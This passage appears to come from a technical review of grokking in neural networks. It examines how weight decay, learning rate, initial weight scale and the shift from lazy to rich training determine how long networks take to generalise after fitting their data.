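Kataria also proposes that networks can't escape memorisation when λ is below about 1, however long they train. This conflicts with Kataria's own results, in which more than half of the networks generalised at some lower values of λ.

### The learning rate is less predictable

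Measurements of how the delay depends on η are less consistent. In the March preprint, Truong and colleagues held λ at 1 and lowered η from 0.002 to 0.0001. The mean generalisation time rose from 840 updates to 100,350, a 119-fold increase for a twentyfold decrease in η. Measured in half-lives, it rose from 2.4 to 14.5, although we would expect it to stay constant.

The team nevertheless says the result confirms that generalisation time is proportional to 1/η, because a straight line explains 92% of the variance. But that line predicts negative generalisation times at the two highest learning rates. A second test combined three learning rates with three values of λ. The product of generalisation time and ηλ had a standard deviation 2.7 times its mean, far too much scatter to confirm a common scale.

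In a later preprint, from May, Truong and colleagues found that the delay was proportional to the learning rate η to the power −1.02 ± 0.08 and the weight decay λ to the power −1.26 ± 0.21, over a similar range of learning rates. The exponent for η is about −0.5, −1 or −1.6, depending on the experiment.

Lowering η in AdamW slows decay and also reduces the norm at which the weights settle, which may explain some of this. Gradient steps keep pushing the weights outward while decay pulls them in, and the squared norm levels off at a value roughly proportional to η/λ. Halving η at a fixed λ therefore doubles the half-life and halves that value, which may push a network closer to the excessive decay seen at λ = 2.

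### Why λ can't be compared between papers

A value of λ means little without the learning rate and the form of decay. In Manir and Rupa's experiments, the mean delay was shortest at λ = 0.001 for a four-layer feed-forward network using SGD with η = 0.03, and at λ = 5 for a one-layer transformer using AdamW with η = 0.001. These two values are further apart than the default values of λ for the two optimisers.

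These values of λ differ by a factor of 5,000, but the products ηλ differ by a factor of only about 170. The SGD runs also used momentum, which multiplies the total effect of each gradient and its coupled decay by about ten, so the effective difference is about 17-fold.

AdamW and SGD also respond differently to the same learning rate and weight decay. Truong and colleagues trained five AdamW networks for comparison with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, and all five generalised. In SGD networks with the same settings, the weights shrank almost to zero and the networks never fitted the data. AdamW rescales gradients, which SGD does not do, so even small gradients can counteract weight decay in AdamW.

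In Manir and Rupa's feed-forward network, the delay was nearly proportional to 1/λ until training failed. When λ rose tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, the mean delay fell nearly ninefold, from 220,000 updates to 25,333. But at λ = 0.002, just double that, none of the three networks fitted the training data within 60,000 updates.

Their transformer results are much noisier. The mean delay fell from about 203,000 updates at λ = 0.1 to 35,000 at λ = 0.5. As λ increased further, it rose to 44,000 and then 65,000, before falling to 24,000 at λ = 5. Each mean comes from three random starts. When the team repeated λ = 5 with five starts, the mean was 50,800, the same as for λ = 1, also with five starts. The evidence for an optimum at λ = 5 is therefore weak.

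Delays can differ widely even when η, λ and the optimiser are the same. With AdamW, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a one-layer transformer had a mean delay of 44,000 updates in Manir and Rupa's sweep and about 1,000 in the March preprint. Manir and Rupa's networks trained on 20% of the table instead of 50%, were four times as wide and used the whole training set for every update. The smaller training share is probably the main reason for the longer delay.

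### Predicting the delay

The May preprint by Truong and colleagues treats the delay as a first-passage time, the time the squared weight norm V takes to fall to a level V⋆ near which the network generalises:

delay ≈ log(V_mem / V⋆) / (2κηλ)

The 2 appears because the squared norm decays twice as fast as the norm. The correction factor κ is 1 if the weights shrink as fast as they would with no gradient, and less than 1 if gradients partly offset the shrinkage.

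For one-layer transformers, the measured value of κ is about 0.24. If the squared norm has to fall tenfold, its natural logarithm falls by 2.30, so with η = 0.001 and λ = 1 the predicted delay is 2.30/0.00048, or about 4,800 updates. Halving λ doubles the predicted delay. Doubling V_mem adds only about 1,400 updates, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the norm.

Truong and colleagues set κ and V⋆ using runs at one combination of η, λ and modulus, then predicted the delays of 26 other runs, which varied by a factor of 41. The mean error was 17.7%, slightly below the variation of about 20% between random starts at the same settings. Across a wider set of 46 runs that included other tasks, the mean error was 23.3%. This is the most accurate prediction of the delay so far, but the formula needs V_mem, so it can't be used until a network has fitted its data.

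The correction factor also has to be measured for each kind of network, because the team could not derive it from AdamW's settings. It ranged from about 0.18 for a two-layer transformer with layer normalisation to 0.37 for one without it.

Measurements in both preprints show that the squared norm shrinks more slowly under AdamW than under free decay, although the March preprint concludes that AdamW speeds up decay by 40%. It reports that the squared norm shrank by about 0.14% per update when ηλ was 0.001, but free decay would shrink it by 0.2%, so the measured rate was 30% slower. The May preprint makes the comparison correctly and finds an even larger slowdown. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the fitting method, because only the March fits allow the norm to level off above zero.

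The evidence for the logarithm of the norm ratio is also weaker than the evidence for 1/(ηλ). In the March experiments on seven moduli, delays correlated at 0.91 with the predictions from the norm ratio. In the May runs, however, the delay tended to fall slightly as the logarithm of the ratio rose, when it should have risen in proportion. This relationship explained only 8% of the variance. Most of the formula's accuracy over a 41-fold range therefore probably comes from 1/(ηλ).

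The norm ratio also has difficulty explaining the delay for multiplication. In the March preprint, networks learning multiplication modulo 97 had delays about 3.5 times as long as those learning addition. The team says the larger norm ratio predicts this, but the logarithm of the ratio was only about 1.2 times as large. Multiplication by zero may cause the longer delay, since it adds a special case to a table that otherwise has the same structure as addition. When Manir and Rupa left out zeros, multiplication took no longer than addition.

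### Removing decay during the plateau

Varying λ between runs changes all of training, including how the network first fits the data. To isolate the effect of decay during the plateau, Truong and colleagues trained networks normally until they fitted their data, then either removed weight decay or held the norm at its current value. None of the six altered networks generalised, while all three that kept ordinary decay did.

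The two changes are almost the same test, because decay multiplies every weight by the same factor and scaling the weights back to a fixed norm cancels it. The results show that decay was still needed after fitting in this setup, but not that the norm has to keep falling. In Truong's single-author experiments on effective rank, networks generalised with the norm fixed throughout training, at values closer to those at which freely trained networks generalise. The size of the fixed norm may therefore have stopped the six networks from generalising.

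Six runs at one setting also can't show that removing weight decay prevents generalisation permanently. Power and colleagues' best-known network generalised without any weight decay, although it took nearly a million updates.

The timing of weight decay may matter more on tasks other than modular arithmetic. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* reports that experiments by Ali (2026) showed a critical period for applying decay on tasks that combine several learned rules, but not on modular arithmetic.

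### Other ways to shorten the delay

In Kataria's fit, the amount of training data affects generalisation time more than any other setting. Doubling the share of the table used for training cuts the time by a factor of about 4, while doubling the network's width cuts it by a factor of only 1.2. The effect of data is much steeper near the smallest training sets from which networks can generalise. By Kataria's formula, raising the share from 25% to 30% should save about 31% of the time, but Power and colleagues' measurements on permutations imply a saving of at least 80%, so one power law can't describe both.

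A larger modulus also provides more examples at the same training share. In the March preprint by Truong and colleagues, raising the modulus from 53 to 127 cut the mean delay from 2,086 updates to 585, but fitting time rose from 250 updates to 1,086, so the total time fell by less than a third.

The activation function can affect the delay as much as a large change in weight decay. Manir and Rupa compared ReLU with GELU, a smooth version of it, in four-layer networks with the same η and λ. The mean delay was 196,800 updates with ReLU and 45,600 with GELU. The half-life was the same in both cases, so the rate of free decay doesn't explain the difference.

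Manir and Rupa suggest that weight decay reduces the norm faster in GELU networks than in ReLU networks, since both generalised at nearly the same norm. They support this with a ReLU network that took 6.9 times as long to generalise as a GELU network, but the GELU network had twice the weight decay. When they compared single runs at equal decay, the times differed by a factor of 3.3.

Depth has a less certain effect. All five of Manir and Rupa's four-layer networks with a width of 256 failed to generalise, which they present as evidence that deeper networks need extra stabilisation. But those networks never fitted the training data, and they used λ = 0.002, which also stopped wider four-layer networks from fitting. All five networks of the same depth generalised with a width of 512, a quarter of the decay and a higher learning rate, so excessive decay may explain the failures better than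 depth does.

Larger initial weights can lengthen the delay if the extra norm remains once the network has fitted its data. In the first-passage formula, doubling every weight at that point adds one half-life if the weights decay freely, or about four half-lives if κ = 0.24. This effect is easy to miss when other settings also vary. Across 14 of Kataria's runs, the norm at fitting had almost no correlation with generalisation time (0.06).

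One can also change the gradients directly. Grokfast, a method by Lee and colleagues (2024), amplifies the parts of the gradient that change slowly from one update to the next. Manir and Rupa report in their review of earlier work that this can make grokking more than 50 times faster. This approach fits with the generalising circuit growing steadily during the plateau, because a consistent pull towards that circuit would be a slowly changing part of the gradient.

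Pracher and colleagues shortened the delay by intervening only at the start of training. They trained one network on addition modulo 97 and measured how an update for one answer affected the scores for others. They then pushed new networks towards the same pattern for the first 3,000 updates, before letting them train normally. Across 40 pairs of networks with matching random starts and data, the mean time to 50% test accuracy fell from 20,200 updates to about 13,500, with no change in η or λ. The delay therefore depends on how far useful features have developed early in training as well as on the rate of decay. The method needs a network that has already learned the task, so it is mainly useful as an experiment.

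## How does weight decay move a network that already fits its data?

Once a network fits its training data, the gradient of the training loss is close to zero, yet the weights keep changing for thousands of updates. Weight decay can drive this movement because it pulls every weight towards zero, however small the gradient is. A large network has many weight settings that fit the training data perfectly, which together form the zero-loss set. If decay pushes the weights off this set, the loss rises and its gradient pushes them back, but the gradient does not oppose movement along the set. The weights therefore drift along it towards a smaller norm, while training accuracy stays at 100%.

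### Training and test loss at each weight norm

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed an early version of this explanation in *Omnigrok*. They trained networks at fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights after every update, and measured the loss at each norm. Plotted against norm, the training loss is shaped like an L, because it is high when the weights are too small to fit the data and close to zero at every larger norm. The test loss is shaped like a U, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm w_c. A network with a norm well above w_c can fit its training data without generalising, and weight decay then has to bring the norm down towards w_c.

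If the norm starts at w₀ and shrinks as fast as decay alone would shrink it, this takes about

ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

updates. The first-passage formula of Truong and colleagues has the same form, with a correction for slower shrinkage.

Liu and colleagues first tested this on a small network that learned to imitate another network from 100 examples. When they doubled its initial weights, it never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with weak decay, and generalised sooner with strong decay. The network took the same time to fit the training data at every decay strength, but the time it took to generalise was inversely proportional to the decay strength. When they halved the initial weights instead, the network always generalised quickly.

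They also produced grokking on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits on which networks normally generalise early. They trained on only 1,000 images and enlarged the initial weights. The network fitted these images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later. In runs with initial weights nine times the usual size, generalisation time was proportional to 1/λ for weight decay strengths λ between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, networks generalised sooner than this rule predicts, so something besides explicit weight decay was probably helping.

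Those runs used squared error. The effect was weaker with cross-entropy, for which the team multiplied the initial weights by 100 and used only 200 images. Test accuracy reached 30–40% early, stayed there for a long time and then rose to about 75%.

Networks trained on modular addition grok without enlarged starting weights. Liu and colleagues explain this by arguing that a network without useful features has to sort about p² pairs separately, which takes larger weights than sorting p sums. In their transformer, the weight norm rose as the network memorised, then fell below its starting value as it generalised. When they held the norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value throughout training, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

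This last experiment supports the idea that a large norm makes memorisation possible. As in Truong's fixed-norm runs, the network generalised without its norm falling, so the gradient alone can move it to the general solution if the norm is low enough.

The formula above also can't be exact, because it holds only if all the weights shrink together. If they did, the network's outputs would shrink too, and under squared error the network would stop fitting its data. So weight decay can only reduce the norm in ways that leave the training outputs almost unchanged.

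### A drift calculated by hand

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates the drift with a two-weight model. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit this example, so the zero-loss set is a straight line, but only (1, 1) adds every pair of numbers correctly. The weights start at (−1, 1).

Let s = w₁ + w₂ and d = w₂ − w₁. If the loss is ½(s − 2)², the penalty is (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) and the learning rate is very small, the weights change at the rates

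dw₁/dt = −(s − 2) − λw₁,  dw₂/dt = −(s − 2) − λw₂

where t is the number of updates multiplied by η. Adding and subtracting these equations gives

ds/dt = −2(s − 2) − λs,  dd/dt = −λd

The gradient quickly brings the sum s close to 2. It does not affect the difference d, which only weight decay reduces, so d = 2 exp(−λt). The table shows the result for λ = 0.01. Both errors are squared errors, and the test error is an average over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution.

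| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | Squared norm | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 1.95 | 3.79 | 0.0001 | 1.81 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 1.60 | 2.72 | 0.0001 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.36 | 2.25 | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.99 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

The model fits its one example by t = 5, at weights near (0, 2), and then takes until about t = 300 to learn addition. Halving the weight decay λ would double the length of this second stage. In Musat's training runs, the training loss became very low after about 10 updates, and the test loss did so after a few hundred. Smaller values of λ gave a lower training loss and a longer delay before the test loss fell.

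The gradient is small but nonzero during the drift. The sum s settles slightly below 2, where the gradient pushes both weights up just enough to cancel the part of decay that would reduce s. The rest of the decay moves the weights along the line. At (0, 2), it reduces the squared norm half as fast as free decay would, and this fraction falls towards zero as the weights approach (1, 1). This may be why Truong and colleagues measured the squared norm of their transformers falling at only about a quarter of the free rate, although they used AdamW, which these equations don't describe.

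### What the theorems establish

In a real network, the zero-loss set is usually curved and very high-dimensional. Musat proves two results that extend the example to this case. First, if a network starts with zero training loss, a small enough λ keeps it as close to the zero-loss set as we like. Under gradient flow, the limit of a very small learning rate, the sum of the loss and the penalty never increases. The training loss therefore can't exceed the initial penalty, which is small when λ is small.

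The second result is that the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to the set as the weights approach it. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and any direction along the set is at most a constant times the distance from the set. The gradient also shrinks in proportion to that distance, so its component along the set is at most proportional to the distance squared. In the two-weight example, the distance is roughly proportional to λ. If that holds generally, the gradient's push along the set is at most of order λ², while that of weight decay is of order λ. For small λ, decay alone then determines how the weights move along the set, and they move in the direction that reduces their norm fastest.

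*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves a very similar result that also covers the initial fitting. Over any fixed period, a network with very weak decay follows nearly the same path as one with no decay and reaches the zero-loss set at nearly the same point. The drift happens over much longer times.

Their proof also explains why the time scale is 1/λ. Gradient flow with decay on a training loss F follows

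dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

If we measure time in units of 1/λ, so that τ = λt, this becomes

dw/dτ = −(1/λ)∇F(w) − w

As λ approaches zero, the first term becomes strong enough to hold the weights on the zero-loss set. The second term no longer contains λ, so networks with different small values of λ follow almost the same path at the same speed in τ. A network that generalises at τ = 3, for example, does so at t = 3/λ. Each update advances t by η, so this takes 3/(ηλ) updates.

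The assumptions behind these theorems exclude most of the networks used to study grokking. Both theorems require a smooth network, which rules out ReLU, and both describe the limit as the learning rate and weight decay go to zero. Boursier and colleagues also assume that without decay the weights would settle at a finite point. With cross-entropy the weights don't settle, because larger weights keep lowering the loss. For example, the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained used cross-entropy, ReLU and AdamW with a weight decay of 1.

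Experiments suggest that the drift also occurs outside these limits. Musat trained small ReLU networks on modular addition with squared error and compared each update with the direction that would reduce the norm fastest along the zero-loss set. The updates matched that direction most closely while the networks were grokking.

Musat also simulated the drift without ordinary training. At every step, he set the second layer of a two-layer network to the smallest-norm weights that fitted the training data exactly, and moved the first layer to reduce the total norm. The task was addition modulo 37, with 70% of the pairs used for training. Training loss was zero from the first step, but test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The embeddings also developed the circles seen in trained networks. Reducing the norm can therefore produce Fourier features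 in this simple network, provided the second layer adapts immediately to the first.

Boursier and colleagues give another example, in which a model fills in a 20-by-20 table of numbers from half of its entries. Every row is a combination of the same three patterns. The model fits the visible entries at about t = 1 using many patterns. From about t = 100, all but three fade, and by about t = 10,000 the model has recovered the whole table. Solutions with small weights tend to use few patterns here, as the correct answer does.

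### The same timing in linear models

Linear models with fixed features show the same delay, and their equations can be solved exactly. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim analyses an artificial model with 60 weights and eight training examples. Only eight independent directions in the weights affect the training predictions. Another 12 affect predictions on new inputs but not on the training examples, and the remaining 40 affect no predictions. The gradient acts only on the first eight, so errors along the 12 disappear only as fast as weight decay shrinks them.

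Kim trains this model with momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. Under coupled decay, a weight q that receives no gradient follows

q_{k+1} = q_k + β(q_k − q_{k−1}) − ηλq_k

With coupled decay, momentum accumulates the repeated small pulls until each step is about 1/(1 − β) times as large as a single pull. The weight shrinks by a fraction of about ηλ/(1 − β) per update, so the delay is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). Decoupled decay bypasses momentum and shrinks the weight by a fraction of only ηλ per update, so the delay is 1/(1 − β) times as long at the same settings. In Kim's simulation, with β = 0.95, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.002, the measured rates were 0.00208 for coupled decay and 0.00010 for decoupled decay.

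After the model had fitted its data, Kim also rescaled the part of the weights that lies in the 12 directions. The training predictions didn't change, and the delay shifted by the predicted amount, about 330 extra updates each time that part was doubled. These simulations confirm the algebra but don't show that neural networks behave the same way.

Kim tested this prediction by training a two-layer network on addition modulo 17 with 27 combinations of η, λ and β. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy, generalisation time grew as (1 − β)/(ηλ) to the power 1.01, almost exactly the predicted power of 1. The evidence is limited because all the runs used the same random start and training set, and the fit excludes runs that didn't reach the threshold.

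The rest of the linear explanation fit this network less well. Kim identified the directions that, at update 2,000, affected only unseen pairs, and tracked the weights along them. The weights shrank along these directions several times more slowly than the theory predicts. The directions must have been changing during training, which suggests that the network was still learning features. The theory predicted the timing correctly even though the derivation assumes fixed features.

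Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that a linear model can go through every stage of grokking in ridge regression, which fits a linear function of fixed features using squared error and a penalty on the squared norm of the weights. In their simplest case, the correct answer is always zero and the weights start at random values. The gradient removes the part of the weights that lies in directions the training examples cover. The rest causes errors on new inputs, and weight decay shrinks it by a factor of 1 − ηλ per update, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. The squared error from this part falls to a hundredth of its initial value in about 2.3/(ηλ) updates, or 230,000 updates if η is 0.01 and λ is 0.001.

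Xu and colleagues' general theorem covers any target that the fixed features can represent. Given enough examples and features, the model very probably fits its data early, generalises badly for a long time and eventually generalises well. A small enough λ can make the delay as long as desired. They point out that the earlier theorem by Boursier and colleagues doesn't show that the model generalises badly at first, or that it generalises well at the end.

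A delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) is good evidence that weight decay drives the slow part of training, but it doesn't show how a network comes to generalise. The same delay appears in models that never learn a feature, and it could result from decay building new features, moving weight from a memorising circuit to a generalising one, or removing leftover random weights. The first-passage formula for transformers has the same limitation. Decay isn't always necessary, since *Grokking in Linear Estimators* describes a linear model that groks without it.

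### Separating gradient and decay in each update

An AdamW update is the sum of a gradient step and a decay step, so researchers can measure how much each contributes. Yongzhong Xu's 2026 preprint, *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, does this for transformers on two tasks, Dyck-1 and SCAN. In Dyck-1, the network reads a sequence of brackets and predicts how many are open at each point. In SCAN, it translates commands such as "jump left twice" into a list of actions.

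Yongzhong Xu took five consecutive updates to the attention weights at a time, found the direction in which the weights moved most, and measured the two contributions along it.

| Task | Gradient share before grokking | Gradient share at grokking | Gradient share late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 97.6% | 5.3% | 87% |
| SCAN | 88.7% | 0.2% | 2% |

At grokking, the gradient and weight decay pushed the weights the same way along this direction, and decay caused almost all of the movement. In the bracket network after grokking, small shifts of the weights along this direction barely changed the output, as expected for movement along a zero-loss set. Yongzhong Xu describes the change as a switch from learning to compression, which resembles the circuit formation and cleanup that Nanda and colleagues observed.

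These results only partly match the theorems, which imply that decay should drive the drift once the network fits its data. Here the gradient still dominated just before grokking. One reason may be that the direction of greatest movement doesn't have to lie along the zero-loss set. Another is that AdamW rescales small gradients and the decay was strong, so these networks were far from the limits the theorems assume. The measurement also covers just one direction in one part of the network, and on brackets the gradient later became dominant again.

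Removing weight decay from a bracket network that had already generalised had little effect on accuracy. After further training, the network scored 97.3% on the test set, compared with 98.2% when decay continued, although its weight norm was 40.4 instead of 15.3. Yongzhong Xu concludes that decay drives compression and not generalisation. However, removing decay after a network has generalised can't show what caused it to generalise, and none of the networks trained without decay from the start generalised. When Truong and colleagues removed decay during the plateau, their networks also failed to generalise.

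### When a lower norm doesn't help

The drift reduces the norm whether or not this improves the network's answers. In the two-weight example, suppose the correct rule is to double the second number instead of adding the two. The training example is unchanged, since 1 and 1 still give 2, but the correct weights are now (0, 2). The model almost reaches them at t = 5, with a test error of about 0.005. Decay then moves it away, and by t = 300 the test error is 1.81, with no visible change in training error. This loss of generalisation may be the same effect as the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues observed in transformers, since a lower norm favours memorisation below the critical dataset size.

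Boursier and colleagues state that their theorem concerns optimisation and does not by itself imply a lower test loss. They connect it to grokking by observing that smaller norms often go with better generalisation. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the network finds the smallest norm on the zero-loss set. The network may stop where no small movement along the set reduces the norm, even if a solution with a smaller norm exists elsewhere on the set.

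The solved linear model shows two other ways the norm can fall without test error falling too. Forty of its 60 directions affect no predictions, so shrinking the weights along them lowers the norm but leaves test error unchanged. Kim also proves that, as the other weights shrink, test error can drop below its final value and then rise, depending on how the training solution differs from the best solution for all inputs. Liu and colleagues likewise caution that their U-shaped test loss is "empirically common rather than provably universal".

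Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) set out to replace this general association with explicit conditions in their September preprint, *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*. They study a broad class of smooth networks trained with squared error and ordinary gradient descent steps instead of gradient flow. They divide the possible inputs into regions around the training examples and split the test error into three parts, which come from the data, imperfect fitting and how much the network's predictions vary within each region.

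Generalisation is delayed when the fitting error becomes small before the predictions become less variable. The variation falls enough if the network stays near the zero-loss set for long enough and is approximately homogeneous, meaning that multiplying the weights by a constant multiplies the output by roughly a fixed power of that constant. The training data must also represent the target well, because neither a good fit nor a small norm can make up for examples that miss important parts of it. These conditions are sufficient for delayed generalisation, but a network that doesn't meet them could still grok for another reason.

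## Is the delay the time a network takes to start learning features?

Some linear models generalise late without learning any features, but networks that solve modular addition do learn them, since their weights develop wave-like patterns that were absent at the start. The delay may be the time a network takes to learn features. On this account, the network first fits its training data with the features its random starting weights provide, and generalises only after training has changed those features.

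### Lazy and rich training

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) records how a small update made for one example changes the output on another. If f(θ; x) is the output for input x, the kernel for two inputs is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(θ; x) · ∇f(θ; x′)

where both gradients are taken with respect to the weights. A small gradient step that corrects the output on x′ shifts the output on x in proportion to K(x, x′).

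In lazy training, the pattern of the kernel stays almost fixed, so the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients at the start of training. In rich training, the kernel changes to suit the data, which is what feature learning means here.

A model with four weights shows the difference. Its output is

f(x₁, x₂) = (u₁² − v₁²) x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²) x₂

and its kernel is

K(x, x′) = 4(u₁² + v₁²) x₁x₁′ + 4(u₂² + v₂²) x₂x₂′

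Suppose all four weights start at α, so that the initial output is zero. The only training example is the input (2, 1) with the answer 2. The correct rule is to copy the first number, so the answer for (0, 1) should be 0.

Both coefficients in the kernel start at 8α². The kernel of (2, 1) with itself is therefore 40α², and its kernel with (0, 1) is 8α², a fifth as much. If the kernel never changes, raising the output on (2, 1) from 0 to 2 also raises the output on (0, 1) from 0 to 0.4. The table shows what happens with a very small learning rate and no weight decay.

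| Initial weights α | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Final output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800 → 800 | 800 → 800 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 8 → 8.6 | 8 → 8.2 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 → 3.8 | 0.08 → 0.39 | 0.10 |

Large weights need only a tiny relative change to fit the example, so training is lazy. Small weights have to grow, and the first coefficient grows much more than the second, so the model's output ends up hardly depending on the second number.

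### Why a lazy network fits addition but can't extend it

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, explain why lazy training does so badly on modular addition. They study a two-layer network with squared activations. In one version of the task, the network sees a, b and a candidate answer c, so there are p³ possible examples. It must output p if c is correct and 0 otherwise.

The team proves that the starting kernel of a wide enough network can fit any set of training answers, as long as no input has two different answers. The network needs a width of roughly the number of examples divided by p, ignoring a logarithmic factor. A network with h neurons has 3ph weights, and its kernel can't fit every possible set of answers if there are more examples than weights.

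Unseen examples are much harder. The symbols are arbitrary, so a network with random weights does not, on average, treat 3 as closer to 4 than to 70. Averaged over random starts, its kernel for two pairs depends only on which symbols they share. Modulo 97, for example, (3, 8) and (5, 6) both sum to 11 but share no symbols. The averaged kernel has the same value for them as for (3, 8) and (20, 71), which have different sums.

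Shuffling the symbols leaves such a kernel unchanged. The real addition table is therefore no easier for a lazy network to learn than any shuffled version, and one fixed kernel can't work well for all of these tables. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that any kernel method with this symmetry needs a constant fraction of all possible examples. With fewer, its expected squared error is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero.

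Ordinary gradient descent on the whole network has the same symmetry, so symmetry alone doesn't prevent generalisation. A rich network avoids the limit because its kernel can change in response to the data. The team proves that, ignoring constants and logarithms, about p^(5/3) of the p² pairs are enough for a network to generalise if it fits them with nearly the largest possible margin for the size of its largest weight. The advantage grows slowly with p. The team's experiments used 2p^(5/3) pairs, which for p = 97 would be about 4,100, or 44% of the table.

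The lower limit concerns squared error, and a network can have a large squared error while always giving the right answer the highest score. Whether a lazy network must also have low accuracy is an open problem. The theorem also doesn't specify the constant fraction, so we can't use it to determine whether, say, 30% of the table is too little. The experiments penalised each network's largest single weight, a penalty meant to imitate an effect of AdamW, instead of using ordinary weight decay.

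Measurements of the kernel support the explanation. In two-layer networks and a one-layer transformer, Mohamadi and colleagues found that the NTK changed very little until the network had fitted its training data, and then changed drastically. Starting with smaller weights removed the gap between training and test accuracy, but it did so by slowing the fitting, and the networks also took longer to generalise.

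### Making training lazier

If the delay is the time a network takes to start learning features, making training lazier should lengthen it. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues tested this in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) by multiplying the network's output by a constant. When the constant is large, a tiny change in the weights changes the output a lot, so the network can fit its data before its features have changed. They also subtracted the initial output to avoid huge random predictions at the start, and divided the learning rate by the square of the constant to keep the initial speed of learning the same.

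The main task was polynomial regression, where the target is half the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. The network's activation function has a linear part and a quadratic part, and its starting kernel strongly favours linear functions. With D input values, a lazy network needs about D² examples to learn the rule, while a network that learns features needs about D. When the training set was between these sizes, the network first fitted its data partly with a useless linear function, which raised the test loss. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, its weights began to line up with the hidden direction and the test loss fell. A larger multiplier lengthened the delay, and a small one removed it.

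The amount of data also mattered. With 50 examples the network failed to generalise, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 it generalised without a delay.

The team also varied how well the starting kernel suited the task, without changing the multiplier. They trained the network to learn the kernel's eigenvectors, which are patterns across the examples, ranked by how quickly the kernel can fit them. The network generalised immediately on the 1st pattern, late on the 70th and never on the 100th. A delay therefore occurs only when the starting features suit the task badly but the network can still learn it from the available data.

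The multiplier also controlled grokking on modular addition, on handwritten digits and in networks that imitate other networks. The imitation task, which comes from Liu and colleagues, is weak evidence because the delay depends on how close an output must be to the target to count as correct. Kumar and colleagues show that the delay appears at some distances and not others in the same run, while training and test loss fall together throughout.

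In a one-layer transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, the multiplier and weight decay had opposite effects on the delay. The delay was long with a multiplier of 0.5 and a decay of 1. Raising the decay to 5 removed it, and raising the multiplier to 1.4 while keeping the decay at 5 brought it back. We would expect this if decay pushes the network out of lazy training.

Kumar and colleagues state that weight decay is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for grokking. Their networks grokked on polynomial regression and modular addition without weight decay, while the weight norm rose. They suggest that weight decay often accompanies grokking because it forces the kernel to change.

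They also argue that large initial weights cause grokking by making training lazy, not through the norm itself. The two effects are hard to separate in a two-layer network without biases, where multiplying the output by four is the same as doubling every weight. In the team's sweep, the final test loss depended on the output multiplier times the square of the initial weight scale. We therefore can't tell from a network's weight norm whether it will grok unless we also know the scale of its output.

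*Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports a similarly gradual effect from the size of the initial weights alone. It counts a run as grokking if the delay is longer than the fitting time. By this definition, grokking began when the initial weights were about 0.4 times their usual size for modular addition and about 3 times for a task based on the Ising model of magnetism. The scale at which training becomes lazy enough to produce a delay therefore depends on the task, and modular addition does not need enlarged weights.

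The transformer is also the weakest case for the lazy-to-rich explanation. Kumar and colleagues compared it with a linearised version that kept its starting features. The two diverged early in training, but the transformer still grokked late. The researchers conclude that a move from lazy to rich training is sufficient but not necessary for delayed feature learning.

The transformer that Mohamadi and colleagues measured did stay close to its starting kernel until it had fitted the data. They trained it with plain gradient descent and an extremely weak penalty, whereas Kumar and colleagues used AdamW with weight decay. This may explain why their results differ. Most well-known transformer experiments used AdamW. In those runs, the delay may reflect the time useful features need to become strong enough more than the time before feature learning begins.

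### An early phase of length (log α)/λ

These experiments don't predict how long lazy training lasts. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, derive its length for networks with large initial weights and weak decay. They multiply a fixed set of initial weights by α and train by gradient flow. As α grows, the switch from lazy to rich training happens close to the time

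(log α)/λ

which is about (log α)/(ηλ) updates at a learning rate of η. The expression resembles the formula of Liu and colleagues, in which the delay depends on the logarithm of the initial norm.

Before the switch, the weights shrink roughly as αe^(−λt) but keep almost the same direction, so training stays lazy even though the norm falls a great deal. While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the data. At time (log α)/λ, the factor αe^(−λt) has fallen to 1, and by then the network can fit the data only by changing the direction of its weights substantially.

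Apart from a tiny fitting error, the four-weight model at time t is in the state that training without decay would reach from initial weights of αe^(−λt). The earlier table therefore also describes a single run with decay. If α = 10 and λ = 0.01, the output for (0, 1) is 0.40 soon after fitting, 0.39 at t = 230, 0.10 at t = 461 and 0.01 at t = 691. The model ends close to the correct rule, which is also the solution with the smallest weight norm.

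Starting this model from α = 1,000 would delay the fall by another 461 units of time but would not change how long the fall takes, so the fall is sharp only relative to the wait before it.

The theorem of Lyu and colleagues shows that, for any fixed fraction c between 0 and 1, the network at time (1 − c)(log α)/λ makes the same predictions as a model with the fixed starting kernel, in the limit of large α. By time (1 + c)(log α)/λ, the weights have come close to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest norm, if the loss is squared error, or for the largest margin relative to the norm, if the task is classification into two classes.

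These conditions are necessary for the best solution but don't guarantee it, so the network may reach a worse one. The proof also assumes that:

- the network is smooth and homogeneous
- its initial output is zero
- its starting kernel can fit the training data
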